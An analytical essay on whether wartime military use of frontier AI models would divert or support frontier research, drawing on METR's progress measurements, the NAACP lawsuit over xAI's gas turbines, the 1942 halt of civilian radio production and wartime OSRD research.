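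AI has part of such a theory. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, describe how a model's performance improves with compute. Pruet and colleagues note that the largest models now use more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest of 2010, and that performance has improved steadily. But a general can't use these laws to predict how many more missile launchers a model will find, or whether it will design a useful weapon. There is also no agreed end product, because experts define AGI in different ways, and a lab could meet one definition without changing anything on the battlefield.

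Unlike a half-finished bomb, though, a half-improved model is useful. A lab can release a better model every few months for the armed forces to try. This lets the lab earn trust over time, but it also makes halting research less damaging, because the government keeps a working model. How much the government gives up depends on whether progress is gradual or abrupt, which Pruet and colleagues treat as unresolved. A delay loses a little capability if models improve gradually, but it might lose the whole advantage if a small increase in compute produces a sudden jump.

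Leaders of the bomb project could also see a result. On 2 December 1942 the experimental pile in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and on 26 December Roosevelt again ordered the highest priority for the programme. The result may have influenced him, but he had approved the project six months earlier, based on theory and fear. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, to persuade leaders. One of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that officials had enough information but lacked "visceral" belief. A military exercise in which the newest model beat the previous one at a familiar job would probably persuade officials better than a chart of scaling laws.

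### How the pace of progress changes the calculation

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides the best measurement of how fast they are improving. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

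At that pace, a time horizon becomes 3.2 times as long in six months. If it doubled only once a year, the same gain would take 20 months. Fast progress therefore shortens the delay that counts against frontier research in the time-to-payoff model. In a war expected to last two years, a model that arrives in six months keeps 0.78 of its value, compared with 0.47 for one that arrives in 18 months. To match a targeting tool ready in one month, the earlier model needs to be only 1.2 times as useful, while the later one needs to be 2.0 times as useful. In a war expected to last six months, those figures are 2.3 and 17.

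Losing a month of research also sets a lab back further when progress is fast. At METR's pace, a three-month setback leaves a lab with a time horizon 44% shorter than it would otherwise have had, compared with 16% if the doubling time is a year. A rival three months behind would trail by the same percentages. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, a leader could take a large share of the labs' chips for a short campaign with little loss.

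Waiting is worthwhile if military usefulness grows faster than the chance of still being at war declines. If the war is expected to last two years, usefulness has to grow more than 1.65-fold a year, and if six months, more than 7.4-fold. Time horizons grow about tenfold a year at METR's pace. There is little reason to think that usefulness rises in proportion, though if it did, even a government expecting a six-month war should wait. A model that can work ten times as long on a programming task will not find ten times as many launchers in the same photographs, but it might well be ten times as good at breaking into a complicated network, since that requires a long chain of correct steps.

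The armed forces also add delays that faster research does not remove. If security approval and installation take six months, a model finished in six months arrives in 12 and keeps 0.61 of its value in the two-year war. This example quantifies Danzig's doubt about absorption. A military that needs a year to adopt each model gains much less from rapid progress than one would expect from the labs' results.

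### Attacks on a protected project

Protection could also make the labs a target. Pruet and colleagues describe a rival that is permanently behind and must choose between waiting and sabotage. The rival gains little from an attack if AI improves gradually, but attacking becomes more attractive if it expects a sudden and decisive jump. So the belief that would lead an American president to protect frontier training could also lead an enemy to bomb it. The enemy might instead prefer to steal the results. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. If China copied the model, a president who had reserved chips for it would have weakened his own forces without gaining a lasting lead.

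Bombing would probably delay a determined country without stopping it. One quantitative model estimates how long superintelligence would be delayed by strikes that destroy different shares of American and Chinese AI chips. In the model, destroying even 90% of existing compute once has little lasting effect, because so much new compute keeps arriving. Early attacks on chip factories work far better. No strike in the final year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, even when the attacker keeps destroying new data centres. These estimates assume that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, which might require the government to replace frightened private investors.

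The attacked government can also concentrate its surviving compute. In the same model, giving nine-tenths of it to the leading company, for research alone, almost cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centres and chip factories. After a weaker attack on the factories, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Bombing could therefore lead a government that had been diverting chips to start protecting them for frontier research. It would still have to defend dozens of sites, using interceptors and crews that commanders would want elsewhere.

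New chip deliveries also offset most of the harm from diversion. Suppose a lab's compute is quadrupling each year and the government takes half of its chips once, but none of its later deliveries. A year later the lab has 3.5 times its original compute instead of four times, which puts it about five weeks behind. It has also lost the experiments it could not run in the meantime. A leader who wanted to help the army without giving up the next model could hand over existing chips and reserve new deliveries for research. This would work only while Taiwan's factories kept supplying chips.

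## The case that military use would support frontier development

Commanders and researchers may not have to compete for chips if both depend on the same model. A lab trains one general model, sells it to businesses, uses it to write its own research code and installs a version for the armed forces. An army that plans strikes with this year's version will probably want next year's too, and only the lab can supply it. According to the third view, military use and frontier research are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, so a government hardly has to choose between them.

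Research would gain compute if military work brought in more GPUs than it used. Suppose a lab assigns M GPUs to military work, and each of them brings in k GPUs that the lab would not otherwise have had, through money, permits or political help. The compute left for everything else then changes by (k − 1)M. If 10,000 GPUs of military work bring in 15,000, the lab has 5,000 more GPUs for other work. If they bring in only 4,000, it has 6,000 fewer, and military use has diverted compute.

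### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

The clearest official statement of this view comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. Elon Musk's lab xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private citizens sue polluters.

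Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the NAACP accuses the companies of installing turbines without air permits between August and December 2025. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines by April, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and says they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It wants pollution controls, penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and a halt to the turbines until xAI has permits. xAI says Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that it didn't need permits because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months.

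On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues mainly that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job, so a private group can't seek fines for the Treasury if the government objects. The department attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

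Stanley began by calling Grok, xAI's model, one of only four proprietary state-of-the-art models that could support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks. The armed forces use a version called the Grok Gov Model in the Maven Smart System, their software for combining intelligence data and supporting targeting. Stanley said the model had helped with the strikes on Iran.

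*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Stanley also argued that closing the power plant would leave xAI with less capacity to train and develop future versions of Grok. "If xAI is hindered from continuing to improve and upgrade Grok", he wrote, the military would be less able to carry out its mission and keep pace with adversaries. He was treating the training of later models as part of supplying the current one.

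The declaration is advocacy by an official whose department is xAI's customer. The department's lawyers also told the court that the government's reasons "do not dictate" whether to dismiss the case. Their legal argument did not depend on what the turbines powered, so they had little need to prove what Stanley said. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, is also an advocate, and she rejects the claim in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*: "This isn't about national security". Grok's contribution to the strikes is also uncertain. AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that the targeting programme first ran on Anthropic's model, Claude, which the military was still using in the Iran war in March.

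xAI went further than Stanley. In an appeal brief of 12 October it argued that an order stopping the turbines would make Grok "effectively cease to function", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Yet the same brief states that the Southaven facilities also support Claude and Google's Gemini, and xAI has rented its older data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. A company with that much compute on hire to a rival could probably keep a military service running through a power loss, though it might have to renegotiate a very lucrative contract. It would be more likely to cut training. Stanley's warning about future versions is therefore more plausible than xAI's warning that Grok would stop.

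The government has lost the main rulings so far. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown allowed it to join the case but not to end it over the NAACP's objection, and the appeals court refused to pause the proceedings, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later the government asked Brown to declare that the suit could not continue without its consent. On 30 October she denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Stan reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. Neither of her rulings shut down the turbines or decided whether xAI had broken the law.

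### What a lab could gain

Military revenue could support frontier development because a model costs about the same to train however many customers use it. Suppose the next model will cost $10 billion and the lab expects civilian customers to bring in $9.5 billion after the cost of serving them. Another $1 billion from the armed forces would make the model worth training. If the lab expected $30 billion from civilian customers, it would train the model anyway and the military money would change little.

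Present military use looks too small to make that difference. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the nearly two billion tokens a day that Stanley reported on the top-secret network would cost about $7 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in every hour in the third quarter of 2026. A hundredfold increase would equal only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The armed forces also pay for other networks, installation and support, so their total spending is higher. But a lab that is short of chips has to turn away other customers to serve the military, so it gains only the difference between what the military pays and what those customers would have paid. Military revenue would matter most in a war that frightened private investors, because the government could keep paying after they stopped investing.

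Permits could help far more, because one permit can cover a whole power plant. At the power per chip in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, 495 megawatts could run about 450,000 H100-equivalents. If military work used 5,000 of them, and the government's help kept open a plant that would otherwise have closed, that help would have secured power for 90 H100-equivalents for each one the military used. Help getting a grid connection or new electrical transformers sooner could have a similar effect, since all of a data centre's users benefit if it opens six months early.

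However, the government can claim that much only if the military needs the whole plant. The 27 turbines average about 18 megawatts each, so one could run those 5,000 GPUs three times over. A judge who accepted that the armed forces needed Grok could let one or two turbines run and stop the rest. The argument about future versions matters because, if the military also needs xAI to keep training better models, it has a reason to want the other turbines running.

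Whether military use earned xAI this support is less clear. The state regulator gave its opinion 11 months before Stanley's declaration. The Justice Department's memorandum also cites presidential orders on energy supply and American dominance in AI, which would apply to a lab with no military customers. In another case, the department backed xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* bases its objection on equal protection. AFP describes Musk as a close ally of President Trump. The administration might well have defended the turbines even if xAI had no military customers.

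So far xAI has gained time at most. The court had set a hearing for 24 August on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continued, but had not held it when the government appealed on 18 September. The government's motion may or may not have caused the delay. Even a few months could be valuable to xAI, which says the turbines are a stopgap until it has permanent power. In March 2026, Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines at the site.

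Technical feedback is the least certain benefit. In principle, people who use a model for dangerous work notice mistakes that casual users miss. Suppose an analyst finds that the model confuses snow-covered fuel lorries with missile launchers. If the lab traces this to a general weakness in reading poor images, the fix will also help a hospital or an insurer. But the image has to reach someone who can fix the model. On a top-secret network, only engineers with security clearance could see it, and the lab could not use it to train a public model. The researchers might receive only a general description of the problem.

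Civilian engineers can give fuller feedback and can switch to another model. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some of xAI's own staff used Claude for coding. This gave xAI a direct comparison between Grok and a rival in a skill that AI research depends on. Military users with only three suitable models have fewer chances to make such comparisons.

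### Why the support might not reach research

Work on a military version may teach a lab little about building a better general model. Stanley valued the Grok Gov Model partly for features "found in no other frontier AI model". If these are mostly access controls and connections to military databases, they may help win contracts without making Grok more capable. Improvements to the general model would still benefit the military version, but the reverse would seldom happen. The armed forces might even keep adapting an old model for years, and then they would have no reason to care whether the lab trained a new one.

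Support work could also take up engineers whom the lab can't easily replace. If the military runs three versions of a model on each of two classified networks, the lab has six installations to maintain. The lab's usual tools can't reach those networks, so cleared staff may have to repeat each repair on site. The ratio k leaves out this work because it covers only GPUs. A lab could end up with more chips but too few experienced people to run experiments on them.

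The armed forces may also prefer a familiar model to a better new one. An officer who has learned where a model tends to go wrong has reason to worry about a replacement that fails in other ways, and each new version needs testing and approval. The government ended its contracts with Anthropic in late February 2026, but AFP reports that replacing Claude took time. An army that adopts a new model once a year gives the lab little reason to release one every few months.

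Official policy favours faster adoption of AI. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which the Justice Department quotes, blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Faster adoption would strengthen the military's interest in new models, but using several suppliers makes it less dependent on each one. If the armed forces can run three models on their most secret networks, they would still have two after losing xAI's, and could probably wait longer for its next version.

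### How this differs from protecting a decisive project

Stanley's argument assumes only that the armed forces use a model now and expect ordinary improvements. A sceptic about superintelligence could therefore accept it, whereas the protection view requires leaders to believe that a future model could decide the war or what follows it. On Stanley's argument, frontier research would survive as a by-product of keeping a useful tool up to date.

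The two views also differ on which labs the government would help. A president protecting a decisive project would guard the strongest labs whether or not the military used their products. In February and March 2026 the Trump administration instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that courts had disagreed about whether the risk designations were legal. Three months after acting against Anthropic, the administration went to court in support of xAI, whose model some of Musk's engineers avoided. This looks more like support for a favoured supplier than protection of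 frontier research, although the same turbines also help to run Claude if xAI's brief is right.

The government's language has since moved closer to the protection view. In June its lawyers accused the NAACP of threatening the power supply for "artificial-intelligence innovation" that supports military operations. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) shows that the complaint of 23 October changed this to "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" those operations. The lawyers still relied on what Grok was already doing for the armed forces, so they may just have borrowed the term from xAI, which had used it in its brief 11 days earlier.

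The difference would matter most in a shortage. Suppose 10,000 GPUs could either clear a backlog of satellite images this week or help train the next Grok. A president who expected the next model to be decisive would leave them with the researchers. Stanley's reasoning doesn't require that choice and may favour the analysts, because Grok matters to the Pentagon for the work it does now. In his declaration, Stanley also warned about "limited reserve compute capability". If the Pentagon expects to draw on a lab's spare chips in an emergency, many of those chips would probably come from training. Military use can therefore support research while the lab can still add power and chips, but once it can't, the Pentagon's dependence on Grok gives the government a reason to take them from research.

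## The halt of civilian radio and television production in World War II

American radio factories could not supply both the armed forces and the public in 1942. They had made $263.4 million worth of home radios in 1941, and by late April 1942 they held war contracts worth more than three times that amount. The government had by then ordered them to stop making civilian sets. The same companies made television sets, so that production stopped too, but research on television cameras continued.

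### From a partial cut to a complete stop

A month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials were planning only a mild cut in civilian radio production. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), a trade newsletter, reported in early January that officials would let manufacturers make 675,000 sets a month until the end of March, 25% fewer than in the same months of 1941. The manufacturers had asked for 750,000. Large military contracts were still weeks or months away, and officials wanted to keep the industry running until then.

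The War Production Board (WPB), the new agency in charge of American war industry, ordered a deeper cut later in January. The Heinl Communications Letter (1942) puts the cut at about 40%, while The Ration Card's blog post *January 24, 1942* (2015) puts it at about half. The armed forces planned to buy $2 billion worth of radio equipment over the next two years, including sets for 185,000 aircraft and 120,000 tanks.

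On 7 March the WPB announced order L-44-a, which would end civilian production on 22 April. The WPB expected manufacturers to complete 95% of their conversion to war work by the end of June, according to *End of Wartime Civilian Radio Production* (2017). Shops could sell their remaining stock without rationing, Variety (1942) reported, and factories could still make repair parts. The parts mattered because Americans owned 57 million radios and normally scrapped about 5 million a year, according to *End of Civilian Radio Production* (2022). At that rate, three years without new sets would have reduced the number of radios by more than a quarter.

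*Victory* (1942), the Office for Emergency Management's weekly bulletin, reported on 28 April that 30 of the 55 companies that made home radios had stopped making them by the deadline. Two of the largest, Philco and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), closed civilian lines in plants that made more than 80% of their output. The other 25 companies got one to six more weeks. The War Production Board (WPB) allowed the industry to make about 410,000 more sets after the deadline, half of them for export to friendly countries.

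Some companies stopped civilian production before the order. At least six did so before 1 March, and RCA's large plant at Camden, New Jersey, did so on 5 March. The order also affected parts makers. R. C. Berner, who ran the WPB's radio section, said that about 250 of them began converting almost immediately because the set makers had cancelled their orders for parts.

### The ratio of military to civilian demand

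The 30 companies that stopped on time, together with RCA and Philco, held $780 million in war contracts, which was 87% of the value of all war contracts the home-radio industry had received. The industry's total was therefore about $897 million, 3.4 times the value of the home radios made in 1941.

This ratio overstates the annual pressure on the factories if the contracts ran for several years. Spread evenly over two years, the contracts would have come to $448 million a year, or 1.7 times the 1941 output. Over three years, they would have come to 1.1 times that output each year. Two years is a reasonable guess because the $2 billion programme covered 1942 and 1943. Even over three years, the armed forces would have wanted more from these companies each year than the public had bought in 1941. Most of the companies could not have met the military orders and kept up civilian production without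 much larger factories.

The WPB generally gave extensions to the companies with less war work. The plants that stopped on time had made $151 million worth of sets in 1941, and the 32 companies that owned them held about five times that in war contracts. The 25 companies with extra time held only about $117 million in contracts. The plants still running, a few of which belonged to RCA and Philco, had made about $112 million worth of sets. Closing those plants on 22 April would have left many workers idle, so the WPB let them continue until they had more war work.

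Saving metal was a lesser reason for the halt. The Ration Card reports that the January cut was supposed to save 750 tons of copper. If that figure covers the three months of the cut, a complete halt would have saved 6,000 to 7,500 tons a year. The week radio production stopped, the WPB also restricted new telephone lines, expecting to save about 54,000 tons a year. Nickel and aluminium were scarcer. By February, set makers had gone several months without nickel for the tubes in new radios, and they could use no aluminium in new sets after March. Shortages would have reduced civilian production anyway, but the armed forces mainly needed the factories and the people who knew how to build radios.

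The equivalent ratio for AI would compare military orders with the labs' sales to everyone else. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equals $68 billion a year. The armed forces would have to order about $116 billion of work a year from Anthropic alone to match radio's two-year ratio of 1.7. The Pentagon's use of language models on its top-secret network, worth perhaps $7 million a year, would have to grow more than 16,000-fold to put as much pressure on Anthropic as the radio makers faced in 1942.

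Military work could still displace some research at a much lower ratio, since the labs have no idle chips. But nobody would have to shut down a whole line of business, and the Korean War suggests that governments avoid such shutdowns when they can. In late 1950 the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950) reported that officials were preparing limits on copper, aluminium and steel for products such as television aerials. Manufacturers faced further cuts in civilian set production after 1 January, but the magazine understood that the new limits would not cover the sets.

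### How long the war delayed television

Commercial television began in the United States in July 1941, less than ten months before L-44-a took effect. Set production then stopped, but broadcasting continued on a smaller scale. According to the Early Television Foundation's *Television During World War Two*, New York stations broadcast civil defence programmes, and RCA provided sets and two evenings of programmes a week for injured servicemen in the city's hospitals. Stations in Chicago and Schenectady hired women to operate cameras and control panels.

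Many of the engineers who had been developing television went to work on radar and military communications. In late October 1942, according to the Heinl Report (1942), the government sent draft boards a list of critical jobs in making radio, radar and television equipment, to help them decide whose military service to defer. A deferment could keep an engineer out of the army, but most of the work available to him was military.

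Elmer Engstrom, RCA's head of research, wrote after the war that it had "abruptly halted" commercial television and turned all development towards military aims. His review appears in RCA Review's *Television, Volume IV* (1947), a collection of papers by the company's engineers. He exaggerated slightly, since another paper in the collection, first published in January 1943, describes RCA's broadcasting company, NBC, still working out where to put microphones in a studio crowded with three cameras and their lights.

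Britain shut down its television service in September 1939. Engineers retuned the BBC's London transmitter to jam German aircraft navigation, and television factories switched to making radio and radar equipment. The BBC did not resume the service until June 1946.

The delay in the United States is harder to estimate because television had barely started before the war. Factories made no civilian sets from the spring of 1942 until after Japan surrendered in August 1945, and the television boom came in 1947 and 1948. If the war only postponed the boom by the length of the stoppage plus the time needed to restart production, then without the war it would have come in 1943 or 1944, about four years earlier.

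That is probably too high, because television had other problems in 1942. Engstrom recalled that engineers could build transmitters only for the lowest five channels. Cameras often needed extra lighting outside the studio, and the country had no national network to carry programmes between cities. The industry also disagreed about when to sell sets. The American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?* (1945) explains that RCA and Philco thought the existing picture was good enough, while the broadcaster CBS and the manufacturer Zenith wanted to develop a better one at higher frequencies first. In May 1945 the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, decided to keep television at its existing frequencies for the time being. A similar dispute could have discouraged buyers in 1943 even without the war. A delay of two to four years therefore seems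 most likely, but it might have been only one year if these problems would have taken long enough to solve in peacetime.

Television technology may have advanced faster during the war than it would have in peacetime. David Sarnoff, RCA's president, wrote in the same collection that research accelerated by the war had brought television to a point that "might not have been expected at least until 1950". If he was right, the war advanced the technology by about three years, although it delayed sales by several years. Sarnoff had an interest in making television sound advanced because RCA was about to sell it to the public, but the company's new camera tube supports at least part of his claim.

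### The image orthicon

The first commercial television cameras used a tube called the iconoscope, which needed so much light that performers usually sweated, according to *RCA 1850A Iconoscope and 7295C Image Orthicon* (2025). Its replacement, the image orthicon, could produce a picture of a white surface in full moonlight. Albert Rose, Paul Weimer and Harold Law developed it at RCA and described how it works in a 1946 paper that RCA Review reprinted.

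A lens focuses the scene on a thin light-sensitive layer at the front of the tube. The layer gives off more electrons where the scene is brighter. An electric field accelerates these electrons towards a sheet of glass a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Each electron that hits the glass knocks out more than one other electron, and a fine metal mesh collects those knocked out. The bright parts of the scene therefore leave patches of positive charge on the glass.

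Behind the glass, a slow beam of electrons scans the picture line by line. Where the glass is positively charged, it absorbs some of the beam. The remaining electrons turn back, so the returning beam is weakest where the scene is brightest. This beam strikes a series of five metal plates, each of which releases more electrons than hit it, making the signal 200 to 500 times as strong.

Only part of that amplification is useful, because past a certain point it strengthens the random noise in the beam as much as the picture. Rose, Weimer and Law estimated a useful gain of about 20 for bright scenes and about 200 for dim ones. The light-sensitive layer and the glass together contributed another factor of about five. Multiplying the gain by this factor gives their overall estimate that the new tube was 100 to 1,000 times as sensitive as the iconoscope or the orthicon, an intermediate design.

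They also tested the tube against photographic film. They lit a subject with an ordinary 40-watt bulb behind filters and placed a television receiver beside it, showing the picture from an image orthicon camera. They then photographed both with a film camera that had an equally fast lens and the same exposure time. At the brightest setting, both the subject and its television picture appeared on the film. At a tenth of that brightness, only the television picture appeared, and it was still visible at a hundredth. Although the new tube was more sensitive, its pictures did not yet equal the best from the iconoscope or orthicon, according to the paper.

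RCA had done the early work on the tube before the war. Early in the war, the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development gave the company a contract to adapt it for military use. The armed forces wanted cameras in the noses of bombs and pilotless aircraft, so that a distant operator could steer them to a target. Vladimir Zworykin, an RCA engineer who had developed the iconoscope, had proposed such a weapon in 1934.

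RCA delivered 250 image orthicon cameras for the resulting weapons, which American forces tried against German targets in France and Japanese targets in the Pacific. According to IEEE-USA InSight, they had no significant military effect, partly because of transmission problems and partly because the air force preferred to use pilots. A programme judged only by its value in the war might well have lost its funding, but this one produced a tube that broadcasters used long afterwards.

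Broadcasters needed some persuading to adopt the image orthicon, which in 1946 and 1947 was the most complex and expensive electron tube on sale and needed regular replacement. NBC thought cheaper iconoscopes were good enough and adopted the new tube only after an order from above. Radio-Craft's *Television Progress* (1948) describes both types in use in January 1948. By about 1950 the iconoscope was falling out of use, and the image orthicon was then the only choice for studio and outdoor cameras for many years, according to *A Brief History of Television Camera Tubes*.

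Broadcasters would probably have gotten such a tube even without the war. The idea of amplifying the signal inside the camera tube was already familiar. In January 1942 the Heinl Radio Business Letter reported that Peter Goldmark of CBS had patented a camera tube with a built-in electron multiplier, the same kind of device as the image orthicon's five plates. Government money probably gave RCA its tube a few years sooner, although without the war RCA's engineers would also have had more time for civilian television. Economy-wide studies of wartime research are a better way to compare such gains with the work that scientists gave up.

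### How far the precedent applies to AI

Radio makers converted quickly because military radio and radar used many of the same parts and skills as home radios. GPUs that run AI models for customers could likewise run a model for the armed forces, if the military could use the data centres that house them. In both cases a government can redirect existing capacity without first building a new industry.

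The image orthicon suggests that research can continue, and even receive government money, after a civilian product is no longer sold. But this happened because the armed forces and broadcasters needed nearly the same camera, one that could show a bomb's target in poor light or a football game at dusk. Frontier AI research might get similar support if commanders wanted models that were better at long, difficult tasks in general, but probably not if they only wanted to adapt today's models.

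Research on the camera tube also took very little from war production, because a small group of physicists and technicians could do it without occupying a radio factory. Frontier AI research uses a large share of the same scarce GPUs that serve customers, so a government that needed a lot of computing power would have a reason to cut it that did not apply to television research. This difference is the main weakness of the precedent as evidence that frontier research would survive diversion.

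The radio companies also gained much larger military contracts as they lost their civilian sales, so they could keep paying their staff. An AI lab that had to turn away its customers would lose most of its income and have no comparable military orders to replace it, so the government would have to pay for the research directly.

Ordinary users would also notice a halt in AI sooner. People could keep listening to their old radios after the shops ran out of new ones, but a chatbot needs computing power for every answer. Cutting it off would affect all its users on the same day, including businesses doing war work. A government would probably start with something closer to the partial cut of January 1942, such as limits on free use, and would have little reason to go further unless military demand came much closer to what the labs sell to civilians.

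## Whether wartime research speeds or slows fundamental progress

Progress can mean new basic knowledge, working products based on known science, or higher productivity, meaning more output from the same workers and machines. A war can speed up one of these while slowing another. Alexander Fleming's 1929 report that a mould could stop bacteria growing was new basic knowledge. Fifteen years later, American factories were applying it by growing mould to make penicillin for wounded soldiers. The image orthicon, a television camera tube, was a better device that used ideas engineers already had. In AI, military money might bring the next model sooner but delay the discovery of methods that later models will need.

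### How the wartime research office chose its problems

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), run by Vannevar Bush, was the central agency for American civilian research during World War II. Bush had persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940, and the OSRD absorbed it a year later. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the OSRD had spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts by mid-1946. That was about a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, but ten to a hundred times what the federal government had previously invested in research.

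Ideas for weapons research came from the OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces or an Allied government. A group of specialists turned each idea into a proposal with a likely contractor, cost and duration. A committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. For medical research, laboratories sent in their own proposals and panels of outside experts graded them.

Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because it had "a better chance of being developed during this war". James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the OSRD's senior administrators, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. Both men judged research by how soon it would produce results, much as an impatient general would, though less strictly. The OSRD signed contracts worth $19 million for fission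 research before the army took over the work in May 1943, compared with $28 million spent on radar by then. Its leaders had disagreed about whether fission had any military relevance, and an outside panel had warned them that useful results would probably take years. They paid for basic physics anyway because the possible benefit was so large.

OSRD contracts required a contractor to study a problem and report by a certain date, but let it choose its own methods. They typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The OSRD could review a project within a week, and most contractors started work weeks or months before signing anything. Several companies refused to take part while the government claimed sole power over their patents. The OSRD then usually let companies patent their own inventions in return for a free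 licence for military use.

This system moved scientists onto war problems quickly. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Some may have given it only part of their time, but much of their other research had to wait.

### Radar and penicillin

Radar shows how quickly wartime research could produce working equipment when the science was ready. Physicists understood how to send, reflect and receive radio waves before the war, but their equipment was too primitive at the very high frequencies that would be most useful. In 1940 the British shared the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves, with the United States. A new laboratory at MIT started work that November with about 20 scientists, and by January it was testing radar sets on the university's roofs. It eventually employed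 nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems. By 1943 it had made enough progress on the core technology to shift much of its effort to engineering, production and helping troops use the equipment.

Penicillin is a more revealing comparison because the OSRD tried to get the same drug in two ways. An Oxford laboratory had purified it in 1939 but could not make enough for human tests. American companies already knew that mould would produce penicillin, so their problem was to make much more of the drug. Their monthly output rose from about 40 million units in 1942, enough for roughly 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. The companies used their own money at first, while the OSRD persuaded them to take part and organised clinical tests on more than 10,000 patients.

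The OSRD put its own research into making penicillin chemically, without mould. Chemists had to work out the structure of the molecule and then find a way to build it. Some promised results within months, but the chemists still had no usable process when penicillin from mould succeeded and the OSRD closed the programme. Gross and Sampat mention unexpected scientific difficulties, poor exchange of information with British chemists and a shortage of penicillin for testing. But what the chemists learned helped others develop important new penicillins in the 1950s.

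Urgency and money therefore increased output about 16,000-fold where a method already worked, but they could not produce a discovery on schedule. One drug cannot prove a general rule, and the chemistry might have taken just as long in peacetime. Still, both efforts had the same agency and customer during the same war, so differences in funding or motivation are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

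The search for malaria drugs was somewhere between these two. Researchers knew how to test a compound but not which one would work. The OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Soldiers mostly took atabrine, a prewar drug, once researchers had shown in 1943 that it was safe and effective. The search also produced chloroquine, which arrived too late for the war but transformed malaria treatment afterwards.

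### What wartime research left behind

In another study, *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat used National Archives records of all OSRD contracts to compare patenting in places and technologies that had received a lot of OSRD support with patenting in those that had received little. Patenting grew more after the war in the heavily supported places and fields, and the difference lasted for decades. Wartime research also helped create centres of high-tech industry and shifted the direction of American invention as a whole.

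This is good evidence that a few years of military research can change what a country invents for a long time, but much weaker evidence that basic science advanced faster. Patents cover useful inventions, so a physicist who measures a property of the uranium nucleus may add to knowledge without adding a patent. Comparing places can also exaggerate the national gain. If 100 engineers who each patent one invention a year move from an unsupported county to a supported one, the gap in annual patents between the counties grows by 200 while the national total stays the same. The armed forces also kept buying research after 1945, so some of the later growth may reflect Cold War contracts in the same fields.

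Another measure of patents suggests that the war slowed invention. Bryan Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of American patents from 1840 to 2010 to find breakthroughs, which they defined as patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled many later ones. The number of breakthroughs peaked in the 1930s and fell noticeably during the war, according to Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), which quotes the economic historian Alexander Field. However, OSRD research led to nearly 8,000 inventions but only 3,000 patents. Patents miss much of the wartime work, so the fall in breakthroughs probably overstates the fall in invention.

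Bush believed the war had used up basic knowledge faster than scientists replaced it. Field quotes the economist David Mowery, who says Bush's 1945 report consistently treated the wartime achievements as "a depletion of the reservoir of basic scientific knowledge". Bush was asking the government to fund basic research, so he had a reason to emphasise this. But his view is consistent with the history of radar and penicillin, which both depended on discoveries made before the war.

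### Field's case that mobilisation lowered productivity

Field makes a broader argument that the war interrupted economic progress. He measures total factor productivity, which is output compared with the combined input of labour and capital, meaning buildings and equipment. It rises if a factory makes more radios with the same workers and machines. Field gives capital a weight of 0.3 and labour 0.7:

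productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

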